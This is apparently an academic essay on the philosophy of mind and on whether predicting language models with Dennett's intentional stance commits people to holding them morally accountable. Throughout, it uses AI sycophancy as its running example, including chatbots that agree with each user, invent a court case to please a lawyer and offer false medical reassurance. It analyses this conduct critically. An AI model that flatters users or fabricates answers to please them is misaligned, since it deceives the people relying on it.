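Desires and intentions may also help to explain what a model's words mean. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a view they call bibliotechnism, on which language models resemble photocopiers and printing presses, which pass on what people wrote without adding to it. They first answer the objection that models produce new sentences by arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. New names are harder for the view to explain. Suppose a coding agent finds a fault that nobody has noticed and starts calling it "the Tuesday bug". No human ever used that name for that fault, so the name cannot have inherited its reference from human use. If the agent intended to refer to the fault, that intention would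 explain why the name refers to it.

Whether a model can have such an intention depends on what intentions are. According to interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Interpretationism is close to Dennett's view and does not require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Other philosophers, such as Goldstein and Levinstein in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both a model's dispositions to act and whether its internal states represent the world. Someone who only wants to predict the coding agent can leave this dispute open, but she does need to know what "the Tuesday bug" refers to in order to understand the agent when it announces that it is about to fix that bug.

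The computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more wary of this vocabulary. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he observes that people say their phone thinks they are in the car park, and that this does no harm because nobody takes such talk literally enough to tell a mail server to try harder. The shorthand is easier to take literally with language models, since telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its answers. Shanahan separates the bare model, which only gives probabilities for the next word, from the chatbot that engineers build around it. He denies that the bare model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, any more than an encyclopedia does. He also denies that a simple chatbot knows that a person is asking the questions, even if we take the intentional stance towards it.

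That last denial is hard to reconcile with sycophancy. A chatbot's praise for a plan depends on who it is told wrote the plan and on what the user seems to want, and the easiest way to predict this is to ascribe beliefs about the user to the chatbot. Frankish makes a similar concession about companion apps that collect information on their users, though he does not think it shows that the apps want to communicate with anyone.

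Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, asks when the word "belief" is appropriate for such systems, and thinks it becomes more so as they gain abilities. He says he never meant that they are "just" next-word predictors. The word fits best where someone can go and find something out. A person can go and see whether a pot is full of water, but a simple chatbot can't. A system that can see images, fetch web pages or run code is closer to the ordinary case, and a robot with a camera is closer still. Many current agents have some of these abilities. Shanahan also grants that it is natural to say that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", and that talking like this helps people make sense of the conversation that follows. His caution is therefore compatible with using the intentional stance for prediction. Even Fenoglio (2026), who argues in *Asymmetric Communication*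 that attributing agency to language models is a category mistake, could use the stance to guess a chatbot's next reply.

### The model, the conversation or the character?

Suppose two people, one for rent control and one against it, ask the same chatbot about it, and the chatbot agrees with each of them. If the predictor ascribes beliefs about rent control to the model as a whole, those beliefs will contradict each other. Within either conversation, though, the replies may be consistent, and someone who has read the first half can predict much of the second. The desire to please shows up in both conversations, so it makes sense to ascribe that to the model. The right target for the stance may depend on what the predictor wants to predict.

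Philosophers disagree about which of these things a user is talking to. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does. He argues that this quasi-agent is a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, not the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account concentrates on the mechanics of the exchange and leaves out what it is like to take part in one. Those mechanics still matter a good deal for prediction.

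*Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the alternatives. If the individual is supposed to last through a conversation, it can't be the hardware, because different machines may handle different stages. It might be a virtual instance, meaning one model running on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at greater length. The user has then talked to two individuals on the virtual instance view, but only one on Chalmers's thread view, because the second model took over the record of the conversation from the first. *Where is the Mind?* favours the virtual instance view even in these cases.

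A predictor can use the thread to anticipate what the replies will take for granted, but the virtual instance is a better guide to how the system will tend to respond. After a switch to a new model, the earlier messages are still in the input, so she can expect the new model to keep track of the user's opinions and any plan the first model proposed. But the new model may have been trained differently, and it may flatter less.

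We can also take the intentional stance toward a character. Shanahan explained in 2022 that a simple chatbot puts hidden text before the user's question to introduce a conversation between a user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and the model then continues the script. In 2024 he added that describing this as role play lets people use human terms "with a degree of impunity". A theatregoer who knows that Iago is a schemer can predict that he will lie to Othello without supposing that the actor is dishonest. In the same way, a user can predict what the Assistant will say without deciding what the model itself believes. In their persona selection model, Marks, Lindsey and Olah similarly describe post-training as a process that settles which character the Assistant is.

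Thinking of a chatbot as playing a character lets us make some predictions that we would not make from its wish to please or its raters' preferences. Character traits tend to occur together, so an assistant that gushes over bad poems will probably also apologise for mistakes it did not make. A user can also change the character. If he tells the chatbot to play a blunt editor, it may criticise the poem it has just praised, although neither its training nor its user has changed. Even then, the character may not be fixed. Shanahan describes systems that play a distribution of characters at once. Several characters may fit the conversation so far, so a user who asks for the same reply twice may get honest criticism the first time and flattery the second.

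*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that these characters exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. On this account, a character emerges as the user and the model each try to predict the other and to make themselves predictable. Illusionists reply that the characters don't exist and so can't have minds. The paper also makes the more modest claim that it may be useful to treat characters as if they had beliefs and desires that persist through a conversation. Prediction needs only this modest claim, which an illusionist could accept.

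### How much does a goal improve a prediction?

People readily see intentions. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which viewers described a film of moving triangles and circles as a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. They also warn that better chatbot performance could strengthen this tendency without justifying it. So a strong impression that a model wants to please is poor evidence that ascribing that wish to it improves our predictions. To find out, we have to compare predictions made with and without assuming the wish.

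Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. A device, in their sense, is a system described by a rule that gives its output for each input. An agent is a system described by a goal that it pursues with some rate of error. An observer who starts out thinking that the two are equally likely can use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does:

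P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability that agents would behave in the observed way, averaged over all the goals and error rates considered, and M_device is the same average for devices. The calculation favours whichever kind of description makes the behaviour less surprising without too many special assumptions. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. A full description of the network as a device is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

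They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The table gives the surprise of each path, in nats, under the two descriptions. Each extra nat means the path is about 2.7 times less probable under that description, so lower numbers are better.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
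| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The results depend on which goals the observer considers. The only goals allowed were reaching one of the four balloons, so the wall-following triangle could not count as an agent that wanted to stay near walls. The triangle that switched goals counted as an agent only because the calculation allowed for such changes. Without that allowance, the surprise of its movements under the agent description rose to 92.1 nats, and the device description would have fit better.

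The same method can be applied to sycophancy. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot 100 questions, each with two possible answers, A and B. The user first states his own opinion, which is A half the time and B half the time, and he is right on half of the questions. The chatbot agrees with him 90 times, and it makes no difference which answer he gave or whether he was right. Consider an agent description on which the chatbot wants to agree and succeeds with probability 0.9. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the 100 replies is

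90 × ln 0.9 + 10 × ln 0.1 ≈ −9.5 − 23.0 = −32.5

A uniform guess gives each reply a probability of one half, for a total log probability of 100 × ln 0.5 ≈ −69.3. The agent description scores about 36.8 nats higher, so it makes the replies roughly 10¹⁶ times more probable than the uniform guess does.

Blind guessing is easy to beat, though, and the researcher chose the figure of 0.9 after seeing the results. Orseau and colleagues' formulas correct for that choice by averaging over all possible error rates, which raises the agent's surprise from 32.5 to 35.1 nats. A device with one rule for when the user says A and another for when he says B has a surprise of 37.0 nats, which makes the probability that the chatbot is an agent 87%. But if the device has the single rule "repeat the user's answer", its surprise is also 35.1 nats and the probability falls to 50%. The hypothesis that the chatbot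 wants to agree and the hypothesis that it echoes its user predict these 100 replies equally well. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to vary the circumstances, for instance with a user who asks for criticism. The formulas also leave out the training account, because Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a narrower question, which is how much better than chance we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They express the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

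MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

D is a decision the system makes, s is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of options it has. Each π′ is a hypothetical way of behaving that achieves a certain average level of U and is otherwise as random as possible. Together they cover every level of competence, so a system doesn't have to be perfect to count as pursuing a goal. The formula adds up how much better π′ predicts each decision than a uniform guess, averages this over what the system actually does (the E), and keeps the result for the best-fitting π′.

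In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats per decision, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. The sycophantic chatbot, which agrees with its user 90% of the time, scores 0.37 per question for the goal of agreeing, or the same 36.8 nats as before over 100 questions. It scores zero for the goal of giving the true answer, because it was right on only half of the questions. If the user had been right every time, the chatbot would have scored 0.37 for both goals, and the scores could not have shown whether it was flattering the user or giving honest but fallible answers. The measure can distinguish two goals only if the test includes cases where they conflict.

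Even a good test may not show whether a goal is an end or a means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system will score at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. So a chatbot that pleased its users today only to bring them back next week would score at least as high for pleasing them as for bringing them back. The score also depends on the test conditions, and two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a small difference leads them into different situations. The training account may be a better guide when conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative, because any fixed way of behaving fulfils the goal of behaving in exactly that way. The researcher has to choose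 an effect on the world, such as the user's approval.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such measures can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and worry that it would count as seeking black holes. But when every choice leads to the same outcome, the formula correctly gives a score of zero. A stronger counterexample is their mouse in a maze without cheese. It also scores zero, however hard it searches, because the measure does not separate wanting something from being able to get it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and others to measure first what a system is capable of, and then how much of that capability it uses. This would help to distinguish a chatbot that doesn't try to please its user from one that tries but misreads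 what the user wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The chatbot may want to agree with its user, to earn his approval or to keep him talking, and a researcher can test only the goals she has thought of. Conversations are harder still because the user also adjusts to the model, and Rajcic and Søgaard show that such calculations quickly become unmanageable once two agents have to anticipate each other. They conclude that a score indicates how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective measure of the system's goals. Dennett could accept most of this, because he always judged the intentional stance by how well it fits. A high score therefore supports one description of a chatbot over the others a researcher has tried, but she may not have tried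 the best one.

These calculations don't include good or ill will. MacDermott and colleagues' measure ignores whether a system serves a goal or works against it, though they mention that a minus sign could mark the difference. Without that sign, a chatbot that contradicted its user 90 times out of 100 would get the same score for the goal of agreeing with him as one that agreed 90 times. A researcher could also enter harm to the user as the goal, and a high score would be some evidence of something like malice. But people also resent indifference, as a sister may when her brother forgets her operation. His indifference would show up only as a score near zero for her interests, and a stranger who had never heard of her would get the same score.

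## Does treating a model as an agent commit one to holding it to account?

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for court decisions that support her argument. She assumes it wants to please her, so she expects it to offer cases whether or not a good precedent exists, and she looks up every one it cites. One of them turns out not to exist. She has used the intentional stance successfully, because she predicted this kind of failure by ascribing a wish to the chatbot. She would resent a junior colleague who made up a case to please her. Does predicting the chatbot's behavior this way also commit her to holding it to account?

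The word "commit" could mean at least four things here, and the answer differs between them.

| Kind of commitment | An everyday case | Does predicting a model as an agent commit you in this way? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical entailment | If you call a woman a widow, you must accept that someone she married has died | No |
| Rational pressure | If you mark down one pupil for a spelling mistake, you need a reason to overlook it in another | Sometimes. If you would blame a person for the same thing, you need a reason not to blame the model |
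| Being part of the activity | If you are playing chess, you are keeping to its rules | No, though some ways of talking to a model come closer |
| Psychological pull | If you give a stray cat a name, you will probably end up keeping it | Often, but people can resist it |

### The tiger and the robot

To show that the intentional stance doesn't entail any moral commitment, Dennett needed only one coherent case of someone who takes the stance without one. His example is a hunter who outthinks a tiger, crediting it with perceptions and sensible plans, and then shoots it. Dennett admitted that we feel a "psychological tug" to disapprove of hunting any creature so wily, but he thought it would be hard to show that the hunter was immoral or inconsistent. The dismantled chess computer and the talking robot serve the same purpose.

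These examples are about what we may do to a system, so they bear on protection more than on accountability. To test accountability, suppose the tiger hears the hunter, circles behind him and mauls him. The hunter can explain the attack by what the tiger noticed and wanted, and he may even be impressed by it, but he need not think the tiger has wronged him. Villagers can hunt a man-eating tiger to protect their children without feeling indignation toward it.

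A critic might reply, however, that the entailment holds only for systems that can talk, since a tiger cannot understand a complaint. Dennett's robot can talk, but he simply asserted that its owner may dismantle it. The police negotiator is a better counterexample. She talks to the kidnapper for hours and predicts him from his beliefs and desires, and she can consistently do this without resenting him or making any moral demand. Researchers who study language models are in a similar position. They already use intentional vocabulary throughout their experiments, as *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out, but they do not accuse a model of anything when they write that it believes the wrong answer.

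Dennett also made a stronger claim, which these cases do not support. He wrote that moral commitment is "just a choice", relative to a person's ends and desires and "not provably right or wrong". But an employer might never blame one of her staff because she thinks that people from his country know no better. That is a choice, but it rests on an insulting mistake about him. Whether we should hold someone to account can therefore depend on what they are like, even if it does not follow from our predicting them as an agent.

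Dennett thought that holding something to account requires treating it as an agent. He wrote that the intentional stance is not itself a moral stance, but is "a precondition of any moral stance". A motorist who kicks her car for failing to start has nothing to resent unless she imagines that the car meant to let her down. Dennett therefore accepted that if physical explanations ever replaced explanations by belief and desire, moral responsibility would be in danger too.

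In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett placed this precondition at the start of a longer sequence. He suspected that people conflate two notions of a person. The metaphysical notion is roughly that of an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent, while the moral notion is that of an agent with rights and responsibilities who is accountable for what it does. He ordered his six conditions of personhood by their dependence on one another. The first three, which come together, are being rational, having beliefs and desires, and being the object of a certain stance. A system must meet all three before it can take the same stance toward others, which it must be able to do before it can communicate in words. Verbal communication is in turn required for the special kind of consciousness that some philosophers require of moral agents. Meeting the conditions at one step never guarantees that a system meets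 the next. A potted ivy that "seeks" the light around a corner is an intentional system of a very low grade, but nobody would hold it accountable for what it does.

The lawyer may still feel that she should explain why she would blame a junior colleague who made up a case but not the chatbot, when she ascribes the same wish to both. If she would resent the colleague for being ready to please her rather than tell the truth, she needs to find some difference between him and the chatbot. This is easy with the tiger, because nobody can explain to a tiger what it has done to its victim. It is harder with a chatbot that apologises and offers to check its other citations. She might say that the chatbot does not understand its own apology, but she would have to defend that claim about the model.

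This is rational pressure, and a good reason would relieve it. Its strength depends on how similar the two situations are. To predict that the chatbot would invent a case, the lawyer had to ascribe to it a wish to please her, but no attitude, callous or otherwise, about what would happen to her in court. But she would probably assume that her colleague knew what was at stake for her and took the risk anyway, and she may resent him mostly for that.

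That leaves the psychological pull toward holding a model to account, which Dennett conceded from the start. Experiments can test how strong it is and how often people give in to it, but feeling the pull is not a reason to do so. Someone who snaps at a chatbot and then feels silly has felt the pull and decided that it was misleading.

### Does ascribing a belief mean holding a system to a standard?

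Some philosophers think Dennett separated prediction from accountability too sharply, because ascribing beliefs to a system already involves judging how it ought to think.

1. To ascribe beliefs and desires to a system is to say what it rationally ought to think and do.
2. To say what a system ought to think and do is to hold it to a standard.
3. To hold a system to a standard is to treat it as answerable when it falls short.
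4. So anyone who ascribes beliefs to a language model already treats it as answerable.

The opening premise fits Dennett's method, in which the predictor works out what a rational system would do. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, sorts the norms involved into evidential norms about what to believe given the evidence, evaluative norms about what to desire given one's needs, and executive norms about what to do given those beliefs and desires. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, denies that such norms are essential to having beliefs. He argues that nobody has a unified account of what rationality requires, and that psychologists often explain systematic fallacies without presupposing that people are rational. For example, a psychologist can say that a gambler bets on tails because he believes tails is "due" after five heads, without implying that he ought to believe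 it.

Even if Rey is wrong, the argument relies on two meanings of "ought". Dennett imagined a man asking him whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Dennett works it out and says yes. "I know that it should, but will it?" the man replies, explaining that his wife designed the calculator and is no mathematician. If the calculator shows 107, it has fallen short of a standard, but nobody would hold it to account for that, though someone might criticize its designer. Similarly, when we predict that a mouse will go to the cheese because that is what it ought to do, we are using "ought" to work out what will happen.

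*Is intentional ascription intrinsically normative?* cites Dennett's 1987 summary of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things as beliefs, but talk of them is "practically indispensable". A predictor who accepts this view can apply her own standards of good reasoning to a model without supposing that it owes her anything.

McGeer's deeper objection is that prediction is not the main purpose of ascribing beliefs to people. Her subject is folk psychology, the everyday practice of making sense of behaviour through beliefs, desires and feelings, which she compares to learning chess. When an opponent makes a nonsensical move, McGeer's player concludes that one of them has broken the rules of their shared game, rather than trying to work out what strange rules he is following. The two players then sort out who broke them. Dennett's player, by contrast, treats a foolish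 move as evidence about how well her opponent will play the rest of the game.

On this account, people treat each other's opinions in the same way. If a colleague insists on something that all the evidence contradicts, the others ask how he could possibly believe it and expect an explanation or an excuse, rather than quietly revising their theory of him. Through years of such challenges, children learn to think and act in ways that others can follow, and adults continue to keep each other in line. Folk psychology therefore helps to shape the minds it describes, which the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls mindshaping. Fernández Castro, in *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology*, notes that this regulative view shares Dennett's emphasis on norms. *The Folk Psychological Spiral* points out that people often predict and explain each other from habits, character traits and social practices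 without considering anyone's beliefs. This gives the regulative view some support, because we may then be ascribing beliefs for some purpose other than prediction.

The philosopher Robert Brandom tied belief even more closely to answerability. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argued that a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment and has to justify it if challenged. Listeners keep a kind of score of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say, and ascribing a belief to someone means entering it in this score. On Brandom's account, if we ascribe to a chatbot the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, we can fairly ask how it knows and object if it later says that Balzac never went to Ukraine.

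But McGeer herself grants the point Dennett needs, which is that any animal that survives by flexible behaviour must roughly conform to the norms of rationality, so we can predict it from beliefs and desires. She says the animal "need only blindly comply" with those norms, without regulating itself by them. We can say that a squirrel runs up a tree because it fears a barking dog without asking the squirrel for its reasons. She also says that prediction and explanation matter more in our dealings with other creatures than they do between people. Ascribing beliefs is therefore part of a practice of mutual correction only when both sides take part in that practice, and a person can predict a model without assuming that the model takes part.

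McGeer points out that we find it harder to understand people from an unfamiliar culture, whose nods and bows follow other conventions. A chatbot usually follows ours, because its developers trained it on text by people who do. This does not establish that it takes part in the practice McGeer describes, since a system can conform to a convention without regulating itself by it. Sycophancy is an example. When a user objects that the capital of Australia is surely Sydney, a person who knew better would disagree, and the two would have to settle who was wrong. A sycophantic chatbot apologises at once and changes its answer, which leaves that question unsettled. Developers also shape models in a more literal sense than McGeer's, by adjusting their parameters. They can stop a model from inventing court cases this way without ever asking it for an excuse.

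Being answerable for one's beliefs also falls well short of being open to resentment, so McGeer adds further premises to get from one to the other. On her view, a competent moral agent needs some minimum capacity to follow moral norms, though not perfect self-control, and a disposition to learn when others correct it. People show this disposition by being sensitive to reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. When someone resents what they did, they tend to feel bad, and they explain themselves or apologise. She concludes that agents with this sensitivity are competent moral agents, that they are therefore responsible, and that we can fairly resent them. Her argument rests mostly on this sensitivity, and a person can ascribe any number of beliefs to a system without supposing that it has it. McGeer therefore explains why people usually both ascribe beliefs to each other and hold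 each other to account, without making either practice part of the other.

### Giving orders to a chatbot

A hunter can predict a tiger without speaking to it, but people who use language models write to them, often to tell them what to do. The lawyer might have begun with "You must only cite real cases." According to Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, anyone who addresses a demand to someone already treats that person as accountable. If that applies to language models, the lawyer would have committed herself to holding the model to account by typing that sentence.

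Darwall gives the example of a man standing on your foot. You could let him see that you are in pain and hope he will want it to stop. This gives him a reason to relieve your pain that anyone able to do so would share, and you could convey it with a whimper addressed to nobody. Or you could demand that he get off, either because it is your foot or on behalf of a moral community whose members require this of each other. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him second-personal. It depends on your authority to make the demand, and if he accepts that authority, he must also accept that you will have grounds for complaint if he doesn't move.

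The same structure holds outside morality. A review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*, the book in which Darwall developed his theory, describes a private whose sergeant orders him to do push-ups. If the order is valid and the private ignores it, he makes a mistake and also, in some sense, wrongs the sergeant.

According to the argument, anyone who addresses a demand presupposes that the other party must answer to them for ignoring it. The lawyer addresses a demand to the chatbot, so she would be presupposing that it is accountable to her.

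The premise about what demands presuppose is plausible, but it is doubtful that the user made a demand. People use imperatives without making demands in this sense, as when they say "sit" to a dog or "call home" to a phone. Darwall himself distinguishes authority from mere influence, remarking that we do not respect the law as a fighter might respect "his opponent's left jab". The user may write "you must" only because she has found that strong wording improves the output. If she adds that she will lose her job over a false citation, that is closer to showing someone that her foot hurts than to demanding that he get off it.

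When a user's instruction to a chatbot fails, we can often tell from her reaction whether she meant it as a control or as a demand. If she rewords it or switches to another model, she was probably using it as a control. If she thinks the chatbot owed her a better response, she was making a demand. Many users probably drift between the two, like someone who swears at a jammed printer. A user may also be making a real demand of the company that sold her the service, rather than of the chatbot.

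Someone who sincerely makes a demand of a model, and claims the authority to make it, is committed to treating the model as accountable. She cannot consistently say that the model answers to nobody unless she withdraws the demand. But a lawyer who only predicts what the chatbot will do and checks its citations has made no demand, so he has not taken on this commitment.

Darwall's theory supports Dennett on the question of entailment. Darwall defines authority, valid demands, second-personal reasons and accountability in terms of each other, and he argues that no premise that leaves out all four can entail a conclusion about any of them. "The chatbot wants to please her and believes that a citation will do it" is such a premise. Accepting a norm does not entail accountability either. Darwall imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet and regards this as the most important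 of requirements, but denies that anybody has the authority to require it of him. Similarly, a developer could describe a model as following a strict rule against inventing cases without thinking that it owes anyone its compliance.

### Is pointing out an error a form of blame?

Suppose a model writes a proof that assumes *x* = *y* and then divides both sides of an equation by *x* − *y*. The user replies that the fourth line divides by zero. By pointing out this failure of reasoning, she has called the model to account in McGeer's broad sense. Has she also done so in any moral sense?

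Darwall's remarks on logic suggest that she has not. Reason requires everyone not to believe things that contradict the logical consequences of what they know. But Darwall says that in most situations nobody has the standing to demand that someone else reason logically. A stranger on a train who fills in a crossword with bad guesses does not owe you better ones. People gain that standing in special contexts, such as when they are trying to work out together what to believe. Even then, Darwall thinks the authority comes from the common goal they have taken on, which is a moral or "quasi-moral" matter, and not from logic alone.

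The user's reply may therefore be just a report of a mistake, or an input that she expects to lead to a better proof. On Darwall's account, partners in a common goal may each call the other to account for errors. A mathematician who has spent a week with a model on a hard problem might think that they have such a goal, and that she may therefore insist on care from the model. She should then also think that the model may insist on care from her, and that it could fairly complain if she gave it a lemma she had not checked. If she finds that absurd, then by saying that they worked together she probably means only that they divided the labour.

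McGeer would resist a sharp line between correction and blame. She observes that people get "hot under the collar" about hypocrites, and she argues that emotional regulation extends well beyond morality. This is true, and a mathematician may be furious with a co-author who divides by zero. But her anger will usually depend on why he did it. If he dashed off the page an hour before the deadline after promising to check it, she will resent his carelessness. If he took every care and still slipped, she will probably just fix the line. To resent the error, she has to see it as a sign that he cared too little, which is a further claim about him. Saying that a model cared too little would also go beyond saying that it made an error.

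### Does talking require trust?

Another argument for commitment starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 analysis of communication. Grice argued that when a speaker tells a listener something, she intends to produce a response in him, such as a belief. She also intends him to recognise that intention, and to respond because he recognises it. A woman who wants her husband to know that it is raining could leave a wet umbrella where he will see it and let him work out the weather for himself, but if she tells him, he has to take her word for it.

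If nobody ever took anyone's word, these intentions would nearly always fail, and people would give up talking. Communication therefore depends on trust. If trust is a moral relationship, anyone who communicates with a language model seems to have already formed a moral relationship with it.

Dennett thought that reasoning of this kind helps to explain why people tend to equate the things they can talk to with the members of the moral community. He replied that Grice's analysis supports only the practical advice that if you want to influence someone who can communicate, you should get him to trust you, "by hook or by crook". A swindler can follow that advice. Dennett also denied that communicating is a higher stance than the intentional stance. He considered it one kind of interaction among others within that stance. For example, someone who throws rocks to make an intruder leave, whether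 a man or a tiger, is relying on the intruder's good sense but communicating only marginally, if at all.

Dennett's reply deals with the speaker, who needs the hearer's trust and may give none in return, but not with the hearer. A user who believes a chatbot's answer because the chatbot gave it has taken its word, unlike the lawyer who looks up every citation. Taking a chatbot's word may be no different from reading the temperature off a thermometer that has always been accurate, or it may involve treating the chatbot as something that could let the user down. The answer depends on what trust is.

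### Trusting a diagnostic program

In 1994 the philosopher Richard Holton used Strawson's participant stance to distinguish trust from mere reliance. To trust someone, he argued, is to be ready to feel betrayed if they let you down and grateful if they do not. He imagined a rock climber who can take either her partner's hand or a rope, and who thinks each is equally likely to hold. If she takes the rope, she only relies on it, but if she takes the hand, she trusts her partner and their relationship moves forward a little.

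In *Intentional machines*, Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2022) describe trust quite differently, as "foremost a cognitive attitude". It is an expectation that someone or something will act in a way that benefits you, when your knowledge is incomplete and you have something to lose. Their example is a person who says she doesn't trust Billy with a chainsaw. She should take the saw away if Billy is four years old, because she doubts his competence, but run away if he is an outraged forty-year-old lumberjack, because she doubts his intentions.

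They apply this account to medical AI using Dennett's stances. A doctor can ask whether a program will break down (the physical stance), how often it succeeds when it is working (the design stance), and why it acts as it does (the intentional stance). A program can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. One that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, might give the most accurate diagnoses available but tend to crash during examinations. Another might be stable and accurate on average but favour the products of a company with a financial stake in it, which would undermine the doctor's trust in its intentions.

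*Misplaced Trust and Distrust* reports that sceptics think it is a category error to speak of trust in machines. They argue that a program has no motives, so a doctor can rely on it but cannot trust it. Starke and colleagues answer that people commonly speak of trusting institutions and even bridges, and that on some accounts trust does not require good will. They then accept for the sake of argument that motives matter, and look for them in objects.

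Starke and colleagues borrow an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a door key once common in Berlin apartment houses. After unlocking the front door, a tenant can get the key back only by pushing it through the keyhole to the other side and locking the door again, so she has to leave the door locked, as the owner wants. Latour called even this key an agent. Starke and colleagues conclude that a medical program can have intentions in a similarly weak sense, because of the people and institutions around it and not because it develops any of its own.

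Their premises conflict with Holton's once we add Dennett's claim that prediction is morally optional:

- Anyone who trusts something takes the participant stance toward it (Holton).
- A doctor can trust a program by judging it reliable, competent and, from the intentional stance, well-intentioned (Starke and colleagues).
- A doctor can make all these judgements without taking the participant stance (Dennett).

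Holton, Dennett, and Starke and colleagues cannot all be right. If Holton is right, and Starke and colleagues are too, a doctor who judges a program favourably in all three respects must be ready to feel betrayed by it. Dennett would then be wrong to call the further step optional.

The conflict is easier to resolve if we ask whom the doctor would resent. If she discovers that the manufacturer tuned the program to recommend its own drug, she may well feel betrayed by the manufacturer rather than the program. Similarly, a tenant who is late for work because she is struggling with the key might resent the landlord, but hardly the key. Holton could say that the doctor trusted the company and only relied on its program. Starke and colleagues recognise this indirect trust, but say that direct trust requires a program to be a somewhat independent agent. The Berlin key does not help them show that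 a program is one. If even a key is an agent, then being an agent in this sense is far too little to make anything accountable, and we can infer little about blame from trust that requires only such weak intentions.

Holton's premise is also open to doubt. Parents may lend a teenager the family car half expecting her to misuse it but hoping that their trust will make her more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, though some deny that it is trust in the full sense. It would be odd for these parents to feel betrayed if she scratched the car. People can also feel betrayed without having trusted anyone. The philosopher Katherine Hawley pointed out that Jesus knew what Judas would do and so could not have trusted him, yet Judas still betrayed him. Some philosophers therefore treat trust as a belief that someone will do what he is supposed to do. On this view, if he doesn't do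 it, the belief has to change, and any feeling of betrayal comes from the relationship between the two people.

Dennett's claim holds on either view of trust. If trust includes a readiness to feel betrayed, a doctor can believe that a program has good intentions without trusting it. If trust is only a belief, she can trust the program without holding it to account. A person can also distrust a program without holding it to account. A patient who tells a chatbot that she hopes her mole is harmless has good reason to discount its reassurance, because she can predict that it will tend to tell her what she wants to hear. She can do this without resenting the chatbot, just as she might discount reassurance from a kind aunt. If she believes the chatbot anyway and later feels betrayed when a doctor finds a melanoma, she must think that it owed her an honest answer.

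## What makes something a fit target of resentment?

A farmer can predict what a fox will do by working out what it wants and knows, and a detective can predict a burglar in the same way. The farmer may be furious when the fox kills his hens, but only the burglar's victim can sensibly think that the burglar owed her better treatment. Since the intentional stance works on both the fox and the burglar, a fit target of resentment must have something that the fox lacks. Dennett and the followers of Strawson have given different accounts of what that is.

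### Dennett's six conditions

The fox meets the first three of Dennett's six conditions of personhood, because we can predict it by treating it as rational and ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The fourth condition is the ability to take the intentional stance toward others in return, the fifth is the ability to communicate in words, and the sixth is a special kind of consciousness that includes awareness of one's own actions and motives. To explain the fourth condition, Dennett sorted intentional systems into orders according to what their beliefs and desires are about.

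| Order | What its attitudes are about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | The world | A dog wants supper and believes that begging will get it |
| Second | Someone's beliefs or desires | A nesting bird pretends to have a broken wing because it wants a fox to believe that it is easy prey |
| Third | Someone's beliefs about someone's beliefs or desires | A speaker wants her listener to recognise that she intends him to believe it is raining |

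Dennett assigned these orders sparingly, following the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule of crediting an animal with no more mind than is needed to explain its behaviour. A begging dog may only be treating its master as a supper machine that begging switches on. It need not be trying to convince him that it is hungry, even if it seems to be.

Deception is better evidence of a higher order of intentionality, because a deceiver relies on what its victim believes rather than on the facts. This is why Dennett took an interest in a dog who got her owner out of his chair by scratching at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took his place. She may simply have learned that scratching brings him to the door. But if she had done something new, such as running to the window and growling at nothing, we would have to credit her with a plan to mislead him.

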